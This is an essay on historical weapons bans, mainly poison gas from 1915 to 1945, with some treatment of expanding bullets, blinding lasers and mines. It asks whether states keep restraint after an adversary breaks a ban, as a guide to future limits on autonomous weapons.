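# When one side breaks a weapons ban and the other keeps it: four historical cases and what they imply for autonomous AI systems

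## What it means for restraint to survive a defection

Since the nineteenth century, governments have agreed not to use certain weapons in war. Poison gas is the best known; others include bullets that expand in the body, lasers built to blind, and mines that explode when someone steps on them. No court or police force can stop an army from breaking such an agreement in the middle of a war. The usual explanation of why armies keep these agreements is reciprocity, in which a state makes its own restraint depend on the other side's. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that in the heat of war, militaries hold back because they fear what the enemy will do in return rather than because the world would condemn them.

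If that were the whole explanation, restraint would end when the enemy first used the weapon, as it did in the First World War. Just after the gas attacks at Ypres in 1915, the German officer Rudolf Binding wrote in his diary that "the entire world will rage about it at first and then imitate us" (quoted in Mattox, 2020, *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*). Britain used gas within five months. The British general Charles Ferguson called gas a cowardly form of warfare but concluded that Britain must copy the enemy's weapons if that was the only way to win the war.

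Japan used gas in China for years. The United States knew this and had gas of its own, but never used it against Japan. Scharre and Lamberth allow for such cases when they add that a state's own sense of what is proper may also restrain it. While everyone keeps a ban, fear of retaliation and a sense of propriety lead to the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell which is at work. After a breach, they can lead to different behaviour, which makes the cases where one side broke a ban and the other kept it more informative than their small number suggests.

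The four historical cases also bear on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Any agreement to restrict these weapons would probably leave out some of the states able to build them, and somebody might break it. The history of the four older weapons can help us judge whether the others would then continue to keep it.

### The four weapons

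Poison gas injures or kills through the lungs, eyes or skin. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits its use in war but allows states to make and store it. The United States and Japan both signed the Protocol, but neither had ratified it by the Second World War. Mattox dates the American ratification to 1975, so the Protocol did not oblige the United States to keep its gas in storage during the war, as it did.

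Expanding bullets flatten or open when they hit the body and tear a wider wound than an ordinary military bullet of the same size. A declaration of the 1899 Hague Peace Conference bans them in war, but police forces use them routinely. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, Britain did not join until 30 August 1907, and the United States is not listed as a party.

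A 1995 protocol bans blinding laser weapons. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols each restrict a particular kind of weapon. According to Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. It does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* lists the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel as parties, but not South Korea. Iran, North Korea and Syria are outside the CCW altogether, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

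Anti-personnel mines explode when a person touches them, and some remain live for decades. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories still have them in the ground. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 states signed in the first two days and that five have recently left: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and finally Poland, whose withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026.

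### What counts as survival

A state shows restraint when it does not use a weapon that it has, or could soon have, and that would be of some use to it. A defection is an adversary's use of the restricted weapon against the restrained state or anyone else. Restraint survives a defection if it continues after the state knows of the defection and could retaliate in kind, meaning with the same weapon.

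Refusing to join a ban, or leaving one, is less serious than defection. Poland became free to lay mines when it withdrew from the mine ban, but it did not lay any by withdrawing. A state that stays in a treaty while its neighbour stays out deserves some credit for accepting a risk, but nobody has yet done to it what the treaty forbids.

Four questions sort real cases of survival from cases that only look like them:

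1. Could the state have used the weapon?
2. Would the weapon have helped?
3. Did the state know of the defection?
4. Was the defection aimed at the state itself, at an ally or third party, or was it only a refusal to join the ban?

Restraint is most often misidentified when a state simply lacks the weapon. Ethiopia did not retaliate in kind when Italy used gas against it in 1935 and 1936, because it had no gas. A state may also need time to prepare. Britain had no gas weapon ready when Germany attacked with gas in April 1915, but it used one that September. An observer who stopped watching in August would have wrongly concluded that British restraint had survived. Non-use therefore counts as survival only once it has lasted longer than the state needed to build the weapon, train with it and bring it to the front.

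The usefulness of a weapon is harder to settle, because it depends on what else an army has. What matters is marginal utility, meaning how much the weapon adds to what a force can already achieve with its permitted weapons. Even for gas, specialists disagree about how large this is. Mattox suggests that great powers may have found chemical weapons more trouble than they were worth, because the wind can turn, protective clothing reduces their effect, and they are dangerous to handle. Scharre and Lamberth reply, in effect, that gas is still useful despite these drawbacks, because the mere threat of it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. If Mattox is right, much of the apparent restraint with gas was indifference, but if Scharre and Lamberth are right, armies that abstained gave up a real advantage, and their restraint needs a further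 explanation.

A government also may not know whether the other side has defected. The Geneva Protocol has no means of verifying compliance, so a government has to rely on its own intelligence, on refugees and journalists, or on its own casualties. It may miss a defection, and then its continued restraint is no evidence of how it would have reacted. It may also see a defection that nobody intended. Scharre and Lamberth give an example of this second error. Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities for fear that Britain would bomb German ones, but German bombers then hit central London by mistake at night, and Britain responded in kind.

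How severely a defection tests restraint depends on who the victim is. Suppose that state A, at war with state B, has used a forbidden weapon on state C. B now knows that A is willing to use it, but A has not yet used it on B's soldiers, so the bargain between them is intact and B may still hope to keep it that way. B's restraint fully meets the definition of surviving a defection, but fear of retaliation could explain it. American restraint towards Japan can be read this way. Fear stops being an obvious explanation only when A has used the weapon on B itself, on a scale that leaves B little to lose.

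Successful deterrence is also often mistaken for restraint that survives a defection. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of gas between 1939 and 1945, and neither used it on the other's troops. Because neither army defected against the other, their conduct cannot show what either would have done after a defection. It may still prove how strong the norm against gas had become, as people often claim.

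### Conditional and unconditional bans

Some weapons agreements specify when they stop binding their parties. The two Hague declarations of 1899 on gas projectiles and on expanding bullets share a clause, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) and DIPublico's *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* reproduce in nearly the same words. Each declaration binds its parties only in wars among themselves, and stops binding them as soon as a state outside it joins one of the belligerents, even if nobody has used the banned weapon. Because the United States did not join the bullet declaration, its entry on either side of a war between the parties was enough to release them from the ban in that war.

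Neither text has a clause on breach. Mattox records that Germany first defended its gas attacks in the First World War on the ground that the gas came from canisters, not projectiles, and that both sides later argued that the other's first use had nonetheless overridden the existing law. The later argument treats a weapons ban as a contract in which one party's breach frees the other.

The Geneva Protocol made that idea much more explicit. Its parties "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, infers from this phrase that a party attacked with gas may reply with gas, and that no party has obligations to an enemy that has not joined. In 1925 this left out colonial peoples and insurgents as well as non-member states. Many governments spelled out these limits in reservations, the formal statements by which a state limits what it accepts in a treaty.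 Usually, the reservation said that the state would cease to be bound towards any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to comply. The Soviet Union ratified on such terms in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to the list in ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, concludes that the treaty had become an agreement not to use gas first.

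A ban of this type lapses when the other side breaks it. Under the usual reservation, the reserving state was no longer bound even if its enemy had gassed only a third country.

An unconditional ban continues to bind a state whatever its enemy does. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) use the words "never under any circumstances", and Zanders reads them as separate commitments by each state, so one state's violation does not release the others. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting the newer treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty uses the same words. Ukraine, a party at war with a state that never joined, says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war is over. According to Global Rift, Canada, the UN and legal experts reply that the treaty does not allow this. Customary law, which grows out of what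 states consistently do and accept as binding, can also remove a condition from a ban. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, hold that the bullet ban is now part of customary law and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states, regardless of who signed it in 1899.

The older doctrine of belligerent reprisal falls between these two types of ban. The ICRC defines a reprisal as a breach of humanitarian law that is lawful in exceptional cases because a state commits it in response to an enemy's earlier breach, to make the enemy stop. This purpose limits how states may use reprisals. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists among the conditions that a government, not a field commander, must authorise the act, and that it must end once the enemy complies. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds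 that the act must be proportionate to the original attack; an act that fails the conditions is revenge, which the law never permits.

A state may answer a gas attack with gas either as a reprisal or because a conditional ban has lapsed, and the two differ in law. Once the ban has lapsed, the state is not breaking it and needs no excuse, and nothing in the usual reservation obliges it to stop when the enemy stops. A state relying on reprisal concedes that the rule still stands and claims a temporary exception. That exception has been shrinking. The ICRC lists the wounded, prisoners of war, civilians, cultural property and the natural environment among the people and things that reprisals may never target, and sees a trend towards outlawing the practice. Britain, however, reserved a right to answer deliberate attacks on its civilians with otherwise forbidden measures when it ratified the First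 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, provided that it first gave a formal warning and that the decision was made at the highest level.

Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has almost no bearing on whether it succeeds, citing treaties that states broke in both world wars and tacit understandings that states kept. A conditional clause does not compel anyone to retaliate, but an unconditional ban can restrain a state in a way that does not depend on its respect for law. The Mine Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also prohibit possession, so a state that destroyed its stocks and closed its production lines years earlier, in peacetime, cannot quickly retaliate in kind if attacked, even if it wants to.

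### An illustration in numbers

A simple inequality helps to show what a defection changes. It is an illustration and no more; nobody has measured these quantities. Restraint holds while

*G < R + S + C*

where *G* is the gain from using the weapon, *R* the expected cost of further retaliation, *S* the cost in stigma and *C* the cost of changing equipment and doctrine. Stigma is shared condemnation of a weapon, which makes its use costly to a state's standing or to its leaders' view of themselves. *C* covers factories, training and manuals, and also the resistance of officers who think the weapon has no place in their service.

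The word "further" in the definition of *R* matters a good deal. A state deciding whether to use a weapon should count only the harm that its own decision would bring on, and leave out harm that the enemy will inflict anyway. If *H* is the harm from enemy retaliation, *p₁* the chance of suffering it if the state uses the weapon, and *p₀* the chance of suffering it if the state does not, then

*R = (p₁ − p₀) × H*

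The table sets out four situations with invented numbers. *H* is 50 in all of them.

| | Before any defection | Enemy uses the weapon on a third party | Enemy uses it on the state, sparing its cities | Enemy uses it on the state without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from use, *G* | 30 | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| *p₁* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *p₀* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Further retaliation, *R* | 40 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
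| Stigma, *S* | 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Change of equipment and doctrine, *C* | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| *R + S + C* | 58 | 52 | 44 | 19 |
| Does restraint hold? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Before any defection, the state holds back mainly because it fears retaliation. An attack on a third party barely changes this calculation, because the state still has its own immunity to lose. In the third situation, the enemy has used the weapon at the front but not on cities, and *H* stands for the harm of an attack on the cities. Fear still restrains the state after this defection, because the enemy could still do worse. When the enemy holds nothing back, *R* falls from 40 to 5, because the state can hardly provoke attacks that are already happening.

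The other terms change less. *G* rises by 4 in the last two columns because retaliating in kind might push the enemy to stop, which is the purpose of a reprisal. *S* falls because a state that retaliates can say the other side started it. *C* does not change on the day of the defection because the enemy's use of a weapon does not give the victim any new factories.

With these figures, restraint survives an unlimited defection only if something other than fear is large or the gain is small. If the other values stayed the same, *G* would have to be below 19, *S* above 21, or *C* above 23. A high *C* gives the least durable protection. If *C* were 25, the right-hand side would be 36 and the state would hold back. But a year of building plant and retraining troops might lower *C* to 20 and the total to 31. The restraint would then end, even if nobody had changed their mind about the weapon.

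The inequality is also hard to apply to the historical record because it assumes that the four terms are separate and that somebody actually calculates them. A government that regards a weapon as out of the question may never ask for an estimate of *G*. An army whose officers dislike a weapon will run few trials with it and report that it adds little, so their belief about the proper way to fight is recorded as a finding about military value.

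## Fear of retaliation: poison gas in Ethiopia, China and Europe, 1935 to 1945

Britain and Germany fought each other for almost six years with growing stocks of poison gas, and neither used it on the other. Fear is the obvious explanation, and it fits Scharre and Lamberth's rule that "the fear of enemy reprisal" restrains armies in the heat of war. They point out that Germany killed great numbers of people with gas during the war but never used it on a power that could retaliate in kind.

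By "reprisal" they mean any retaliation, lawful or not, which is broader than the legal sense. Fear of reprisal can also prevent first use, which is called deterrence. If German bombers had dropped gas on London in 1940, a British gas raid on Berlin would have been retaliation in kind. If Germany had not gassed London because it expected such a raid, that would have been deterrence.

If Scharre and Lamberth are right, we would expect armies to use gas on enemies that cannot retaliate and avoid it against enemies that can. We would also expect them to turn to gas once the enemy has used it on them or they have nothing left to protect. The years from 1935 to 1945 offer plenty of evidence about whom armies chose to gas, but very little about what a well-armed state did after a gas attack on its own troops.

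### The Geneva Protocol as a promise not to go first

The Protocol's drafters did not restrict the manufacture of gas, for reasons that go back to 1920, when Britain raised the subject of gas with the League of Nations' military advisers. According to Zanders, the officers replied that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if used only on soldiers, and that limiting production in peacetime would not prevent its use in war. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought the manufacture of gas would be even harder to prevent than that of guns because of the chemicals involved, many of which also had commercial uses. A 1922 treaty among five naval powers would have banned gas warfare, but France objected to its rules on submarines and the treaty never took effect.

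The Protocol, which came into force in February 1928, therefore covered only use. Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached reservations that reduced their commitment further, to a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan had not ratified the Protocol, so they had not promised even that. NTI lists China, India, Israel, both Koreas and the United States among the states that still keep such reservations.

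The usual reservation released a state from its promise not to use gas if an enemy or any of that enemy's allies broke the ban. Read literally, it released Britain from its promise towards Germany in December 1941, when Japan, which was using gas in China, entered the war on Germany's side. But in May 1942 Churchill declared that Britain would not use gas unless the Germans used it first.

### Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China

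Much of what outsiders know about the gas attacks in Ethiopia comes from European doctors and ambulance crews, whose reports the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1971) used to reconstruct the campaign. Italy, a party to the Protocol, invaded in October 1935. In December its aircraft dropped tear gas grenades on troops massing in the Takkaze valley. By the end of the month they were dropping bombs that each held about 20 kilograms of mustard gas, an oily liquid that burns the skin, eyes and lungs. The bombs worked badly because each contaminated the ground for only 10 or 20 metres around, and Ethiopian soldiers learned to keep away from the fragments.

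From late January 1936, Italian aircraft sprayed the liquid from tanks instead, flying in groups of up to eighteen, and troops beneath them had little chance of escape. By March some ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. The pilots sprayed the ground on either side of advancing Italian columns to prevent ambushes, and sprayed Ethiopian armies that were already retreating. In April they reportedly sprayed Korem, a town at the centre of Ethiopian communications, four days in a row. Soviet writers estimated that Italy brought in about 700 tons of chemical agents, and that gas caused 15,000 of some 50,000 Ethiopian army casualties. SIPRI concludes that gas probably shortened the war without changing its outcome.

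The Italian government first denied using gas. It had accused the Ethiopians of torturing prisoners and firing expanding bullets, and it later argued at the League that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other crimes. Nobody accused Ethiopia of using gas, so Italy was claiming a right to answer one kind of violation with a different and far larger one. The League had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion. These did not stop the campaign, and the League did not strengthen them in response to the gas attacks.

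Japan began using gas in China soon after full-scale war broke out in July 1937. Japanese army papers show that many field commanders objected at first, according to Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. They thought using gas was demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, stubborn Chinese resistance had made its use routine.

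The most common agent was an arsenic compound that irritates the nose and throat, which soldiers released as smoke from candles. For one battle in July 1938, a Japanese division collected about 18,000 candles and lit more than 6,000 of them to cover an advance. Japanese officers told American interrogators after the war that such irritants were legal because they caused no death or lasting injury, and denied that the army had ever used anything worse. But in May 1939 the army had ordered units in China to use "special material yellow", a code name for mustard gas or lewisite, both of which are blistering agents, and to study its value in operations.

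The worst attack that foreigners investigated came in October 1941 at Ichang, on the Yangtze. Chinese troops had retaken the city and were advancing into the hills when the Japanese shelled and bombed them with a mixture of mustard gas and lewisite. The soldiers had no gas masks and were barefoot or in straw sandals. The Chinese reported 1,600 gas casualties, 600 of them fatal. SIPRI also records an account of Japanese troops killing some 800 people with gas in May 1942 in tunnels where villagers had taken shelter. Nobody has a reliable total for the war. Chinese spokesmen claimed 876 attacks up to late 1941, according to an American intelligence file that Wakabayashi reproduces, but SIPRI cites a Chinese claim of 889 before 1939.

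China complained to the League in October 1937 and again in 1938, when it cited a British surgeon who had examined nineteen gas casualties at Nanchang. The League did little more than repeat that the civilised world condemned gas.

Historians disagree about how much other governments knew. Richard Overy, reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's *Holding Their Breath* in EuropeNow (2024), agrees with her that the Allies could retaliate only if they knew that an enemy had approved gas as a tactic, and that they had no firm evidence of this even in China. The file Wakabayashi found suggests they knew a good deal. In November 1941, American army intelligence told the President and the War Department that most Chinese reports of gas use were unconfirmed but that the evidence in a few cases was conclusive. It expected Japan to go on using gas wherever this seemed advantageous.

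Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind. Ethiopia had no gas. China may have had a few gas shells. A Japanese intelligence unit reported that Chinese artillery fired phosgene, which damages the lungs, in September 1938, and SIPRI suspects that the shells were captured Japanese ones. Neither country had an ally willing to retaliate on its behalf.

Scharre and Lamberth would predict this, but another explanation fits equally well. Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers also had almost no masks or protective clothing, and gas does far more harm to unprotected troops. An army that had no fear of retaliation and only wanted the most effect from each ton of gas would have chosen the same victims.

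Japan's behaviour towards the United States helps separate the two explanations. Japanese soldiers used irritant candles and hydrogen cyanide grenades against American troops a few times, apparently without permission from the high command. In the summer of 1944, after Roosevelt had threatened retaliation, Japan withdrew its gas from forward areas so that no field commander could provoke an American gas attack. SIPRI adds that Japan was reportedly prepared to overlook small Allied gas attacks to avoid a general gas war. Shortages of shipping and the quality of American masks may explain why Japan sent little gas to the Pacific islands, but not why it took back what was already there.

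### Why Britain and Germany held back

SIPRI finds that at the end of 1939 none of the main powers was ready to start a gas war, though each suspected its enemies were. Germany had the largest stock but lacked protective equipment, and contaminated ground would have slowed its tanks in Poland and France. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of Germany's newest agents were also not yet in deliverable form. Fear of retaliation therefore adds little to the explanation of German restraint in the first year.

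Britain increased its production of poison gas in October 1939, and its policy was to use gas only in retaliation. The Scottish newspaper The Herald reports that army and air staff officers were already wondering in April 1940 what would happen to this policy "when the gloves are really off". A German invasion that summer would probably have ended the policy. SIPRI believes that British aircraft would have sprayed mustard gas on the landing beaches, although the stock was little more than 1,000 tons. Scharre and Lamberth think that Britain preferred explosives for the beaches and meant to use gas on ports that the Germans had captured. Either plan would have made Britain the first to use gas. Facing conquest, Britain had less to fear from retaliation than from defeat. SIPRI doubts that fear of retaliation would have stopped it, because British civilians had masks and German gas raids on cities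 might have brought the United States into the war.

The invasion never came, and British planning turned to retaliation. In October 1940 the Chiefs of Staff asked for plans for "instant retaliation" from the air, according to the Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). The navy had no part in this; its staff saw no need for gas in battles between ships, according to the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941). In May 1942 Churchill extended the threat to protect an ally, promising to treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union "exactly as if it were used against ourselves". In April 1943 he told Stalin by telegram of a rumour that Germany was planning such an attack, and offered to repeat the warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). By 1943–44 the Royal Air Force was expanding its stock of gas bombs and had a list of German cities to drop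 them on, according to EuropeNow.

A government that relied on such threats also had to avoid looking as if it was about to strike first. Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff in January 1941 to keep anti-gas preparations out of the newspapers and off the BBC, because Germany might use them as an excuse. Germany kept no gas outside its borders because it feared that a desperate commander might use it without permission, even though this would have delayed retaliation. Soviet commanders reportedly would not let their chemical troops lay smoke screens early in the German invasion, in case the Germans called the smoke gas.

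These worries were reasonable. In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, and fumes from the fires turned many of the bodies such strange colours that the Germans suspected gas. They began to prepare retaliation and stopped only when post-mortems ruled gas out. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from a damaged ship, and the Western Allies went to great lengths to hide the release. When a German shell hit a gas dump at the Anzio beachhead in 1944 and a cloud drifted towards the German lines, the Allied commander reportedly told his German counterpart that it was an accident.

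German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents that can kill in tiny doses. The Allies had no such weapons, and no firm knowledge of them until they captured tabun shells and bombs in April 1945, so Germany could have taken them by surprise. But Germany feared retaliation, partly because its experts believed the Allies must have discovered nerve agents too. They knew that Soviet chemists in Kazan had long worked on related compounds. According to an often-told story, they also noticed that American publications had stopped mentioning research on insecticides, and concluded that the Americans were hiding nerve agents, when they were in fact hiding DDT.

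Churchill had no settled objection to using gas first. In June 1944, German V-1 flying bombs began to hit London. On 6 July he wrote to General Ismay, his chief staff officer, that he might in some weeks or months ask the forces to "drench Germany with poison gas". *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax* (Harris and Paxman, 2011) quotes him as adding, "If we do it, let us do it 100%." The military planners studied the idea that month and advised against it, and Churchill gave way.

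Their objections were largely practical. SIPRI reports that when others proposed gassing the V-1 launching sites, the proposal failed because it would have taken aircraft away from the invasion of France, and General Eisenhower was firmly against it. In 1943, Allied planners had already considered whether to start a gas war. One of them, Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, later recalled that they decided against it mainly because gas would not have been decisive in the bombing of Germany, while German gas would have been decisive on the Normandy beaches.

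Germany's military case for using gas was strongest when the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944. The American general Omar Bradley wrote that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach would have made his troops lose their foothold. By then, however, the Allies controlled the air, most German civilians had little protection against gas, and German troops were short of protective equipment. Hermann Goering reportedly told his captors that horses had been a serious concern, because the army increasingly depended on them for transport and they were very vulnerable to gas.

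The last months of the war were a harder test, because Allied bombers were already burning German cities and some Nazi leaders felt that they had little left to lose. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified that Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley pressed for the use of gas in the autumn of 1944. Hitler remarked at one conference that it might stop the Soviet advance, but nobody present agreed and he dropped the subject. Speer also said that he had kept raw materials from the gas factories, but he was on trial for his life and had a strong motive to present himself as having prevented something terrible. SIPRI mentions inconclusive evidence that Hitler did authorise gas near the end. Germany still had something to lose, since retaliation with gas would have made the air raids much worse, and about 25 million Germans had no gas mask in 1945.

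Fear of retaliation therefore explains much of what happened in Europe, and SIPRI considers it the main restraint on the Allies for most of the war and on Germany after it lost control of the air. But as Overy notes in EuropeNow, both sides could also retaliate for the bombing of cities, and that did not stop either of them from bombing. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a total ban is easier to keep than a partial one. "No gas" is a clear line, whereas the rules on bombing allowed attacks on military targets in the middle of towns, and in practice nobody could keep to them. F. J. Brown, a historian on whom SIPRI relies heavily, concludes that fear mattered less than the failure of armies to accept gas as a normal weapon.

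### The Soviet Union in 1941

The Soviet Union did not use gas in 1941, when German armies were nearing Moscow, even though it faced the same danger of conquest that might have driven Britain to use gas in 1940. German officers had expected the Soviets to use it, and General Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, was surprised that they did not do so even from the well-prepared defences outside Leningrad.

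The best explanation SIPRI could find for why the Soviet Union did not use gas in 1941 comes from V. V. Pozdnyakov, a colonel who ran the chemical service of a Soviet army corps until the Germans captured him in 1942. He wrote that the Germans had overrun the forward stores, that gas was complicated to move and use, and that troops had lost some of their protective equipment in the retreat. Above all, he wrote, German retaliation would have caused still more disorder in an army that was already disintegrating. His account includes both fear of retaliation and a limited ability to use gas. Germany had not yet made any known gas attack on Soviet troops, so the Soviet Union, like Britain and Germany, was declining to use gas first.

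### Breaches that brought no retaliation

On a few occasions in Europe, one side may have used gas on an enemy that could retaliate in kind. In September 1939, German engineers were clearing obstacles from a bridge at Jaslo in southern Poland when containers exploded and sprayed them with liquid. Fourteen men suffered gas injuries, and one or two of them died. Ochsner flew to the scene and confirmed that the liquid was mustard gas. The Germans later found that it was a Polish training agent containing a high proportion of mustard gas, and Ochsner concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. Germany accused Britain of supplying the gas and used the incident for propaganda, but did not retaliate with gas.

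The other case is larger and more doubtful. According to a Soviet account, German troops surrounded soldiers and civilians in the quarries of Ajim-Ushkai, near Kerch in the Crimea, in May 1942, sealed the exits and pumped in gas. Searchers later found more than 3,000 bodies in mass graves there. Ochsner wrote that his side had expressly forbidden the use of gas in such places. But German military authorities reportedly admitted that same month that their forces had used gas by mistake in the Crimea. If the Soviet account is right, Germany gassed a power that could retaliate, and Scharre and Lamberth's statement that it never did is wrong.

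In a third case, Britain and Italy went to war in 1940 and neither used gas against the other, even though Britain had gas depots in Egypt and knew that Italy had used gas in Ethiopia.

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to these cases and to the larger ones.

| State that did not use gas | Could it have used gas? | Would gas have helped? | Did it know of a defection? | Whom had the enemy gassed? |
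|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Unclear | Yes | Its own people |
| China, 1937–45 | Hardly, apart perhaps from captured shells | Probably | Yes | Its own people |
| Britain, fighting Italy from 1940 | Yes | Little, in desert heat | Yes | A third party, years earlier |
| Germany, after Jaslo | Yes, on a small scale | Little, in a fast advance | Yes, but it judged the act unauthorised | A few of its soldiers |
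| Soviet Union, after Kerch | Probably | Possibly | Yes, if the account is right | Its soldiers and civilians |
| Britain and Germany, towards each other | Yes | Disputed | There was none | Nobody |

Ethiopia and China fail the test at the first question. Britain did hold back from using gas on Italy after Italy broke the ban, and Germany held back after gas was used on a small scale at Jaslo. The Soviet Union also held back after Kerch, if the account of gas use there is true. But in each case the restrained state still had far more to lose. SIPRI thinks that Britain left its gas in Egypt because it feared German gas raids at home. After Jaslo, Germany still had to complete an invasion that depended on speed. After Kerch, the Soviet Union still had whole armies and cities that Germany had not gassed. None of these three states had to decide what to do after an enemy had used gas on it without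 limit.

Britain and Germany didn't have to decide this about each other either, because deterrence held. The best clue to what would have followed if it had failed is the Allies' plan in case Germany used gas in Normandy. Within forty-eight hours, they would have sent two raids against German cities, each of 400 bombers carrying only gas.

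## Stigma: why gas stayed unused when retaliation was no longer feared

By the summer of 1945, fear of retaliation could no longer explain why the United States left its poison gas in storage. Germany had surrendered. Japan had gassed Chinese soldiers for years, and a few Americans, but it could not reach American cities with much gas and had pulled its stocks back from the front the year before. American troops were dying in large numbers in front of caves and tunnels that shells could not clear. In the inequality from the first section, the gain from using gas had risen and the expected harm from further retaliation had fallen. Stigma is the leading explanation of why the United States still held back.

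### What stigma is

Stigma, the shared condemnation of a weapon, often accompanies a legal duty, but either can exist without the other. The Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States in 1945, yet an American president had publicly called gas warfare inhuman. The law of war also has rules, such as those on recording where minefields lie, that an army could break without disgusting many people.

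Stigma is hard to separate from fear of punishment, since a government that uses a hated weapon may lose allies, loans or deliveries of arms. But a leader who shares the condemnation would be ashamed to order a gas attack even if nobody could punish it. The two motives also leave different records. Fear leads officials to estimate the enemy's stocks and count gas masks, while stigma leads them to reject a weapon before anybody has worked out what it would achieve, or to demand a justification they never ask for with explosives.

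In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) asks why gas became shameful when so many other new weapons did not. His method, genealogy, comes from the philosophers Nietzsche and Foucault. It traces how a moral category grew out of accidents and struggles for power, without assuming that the category arose for the reasons people now give. Price stresses three influences on the gas taboo, which he calls contingency, domination and resistance.

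The taboo against gas could easily have failed to take hold. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, so no army yet had stocks or established practices to defend. The United States refused to join, and one member of its delegation noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to the American view. Price thinks the taboo also owes a good deal to luck in the Second World War, when the circumstances most likely to break it never arose. After the war, people cited the abstention as a reason to condemn gas. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, a speaker remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody in the room knew why he had not.

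Price uses "domination" to mean that powerful states used the norm to rank others. Gas became a mark of "uncivilized" conduct, and the states that called themselves civilized were readier to apply the rule among themselves than to protect people they regarded as outsiders, such as Ethiopians. Governments that rejected the ranking resisted. At a 1989 conference in Paris, for instance, Arab states objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Price also observes that people who called gas cruel during and after the First World War condemned it as a category and seldom compared its effects with those of high explosive.

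Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, developed the idea of a weapons taboo furthest in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), her study of why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, even on enemies that had none. She treats a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition, one that people associate with danger and revulsion and may follow without weighing costs and benefits. She describes three effects. The regulative effect is that leaders hold back. The constitutive effect is that the taboo shapes how people classify weapons and what they think a civilised state is. The permissive effect is that other destructive weapons look acceptable because disapproval is concentrated on one.

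The permissive effect fits American conduct in 1945 well. In one night that March, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Soldiers and marines used flamethrowers on men in caves. If general humanitarian feeling had kept the United States from using gas, it would have prevented these attacks too, so the restraint was specific to gas.

### Roosevelt's promise to China

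American policy towards Japan began with a threat that President Roosevelt did not carry out. The *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* cites authoritative reports that Japanese forces were using gas in China. Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself and respond with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

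Japan kept using gas after Roosevelt's warning. Chinese accounts describe gas attacks during the battle for Changde in late 1943 and the siege of Hengyang in the summer of 1944. How far the warning reduced the number of attacks is uncertain. Its clearest effect was that Japan withdrew gas from forward areas in 1944, so it protected American troops better than the Chinese troops it was meant to protect.

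The United States never retaliated. In 1942 it could hardly have done so, because it had no bases for regular bombing of Japan; sustained raids by long-range bombers began only in June 1944. The larger obstacle was Germany. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013), Thomas Dolan's study of how weapons taboos affect wartime decisions, points to the deliberations of the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British high command, who feared that using gas on Japan would free Germany to use it in Europe, where British cities and later the Normandy landings were exposed. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, by the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, gives the alliance even more weight. It says that American conduct was sometimes at odds with American declarations, and that above all the policy "mirrored the nature of the alliance that controlled it".

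Up to this point, reciprocity can account for American restraint, with an ally's cities as the hostage.

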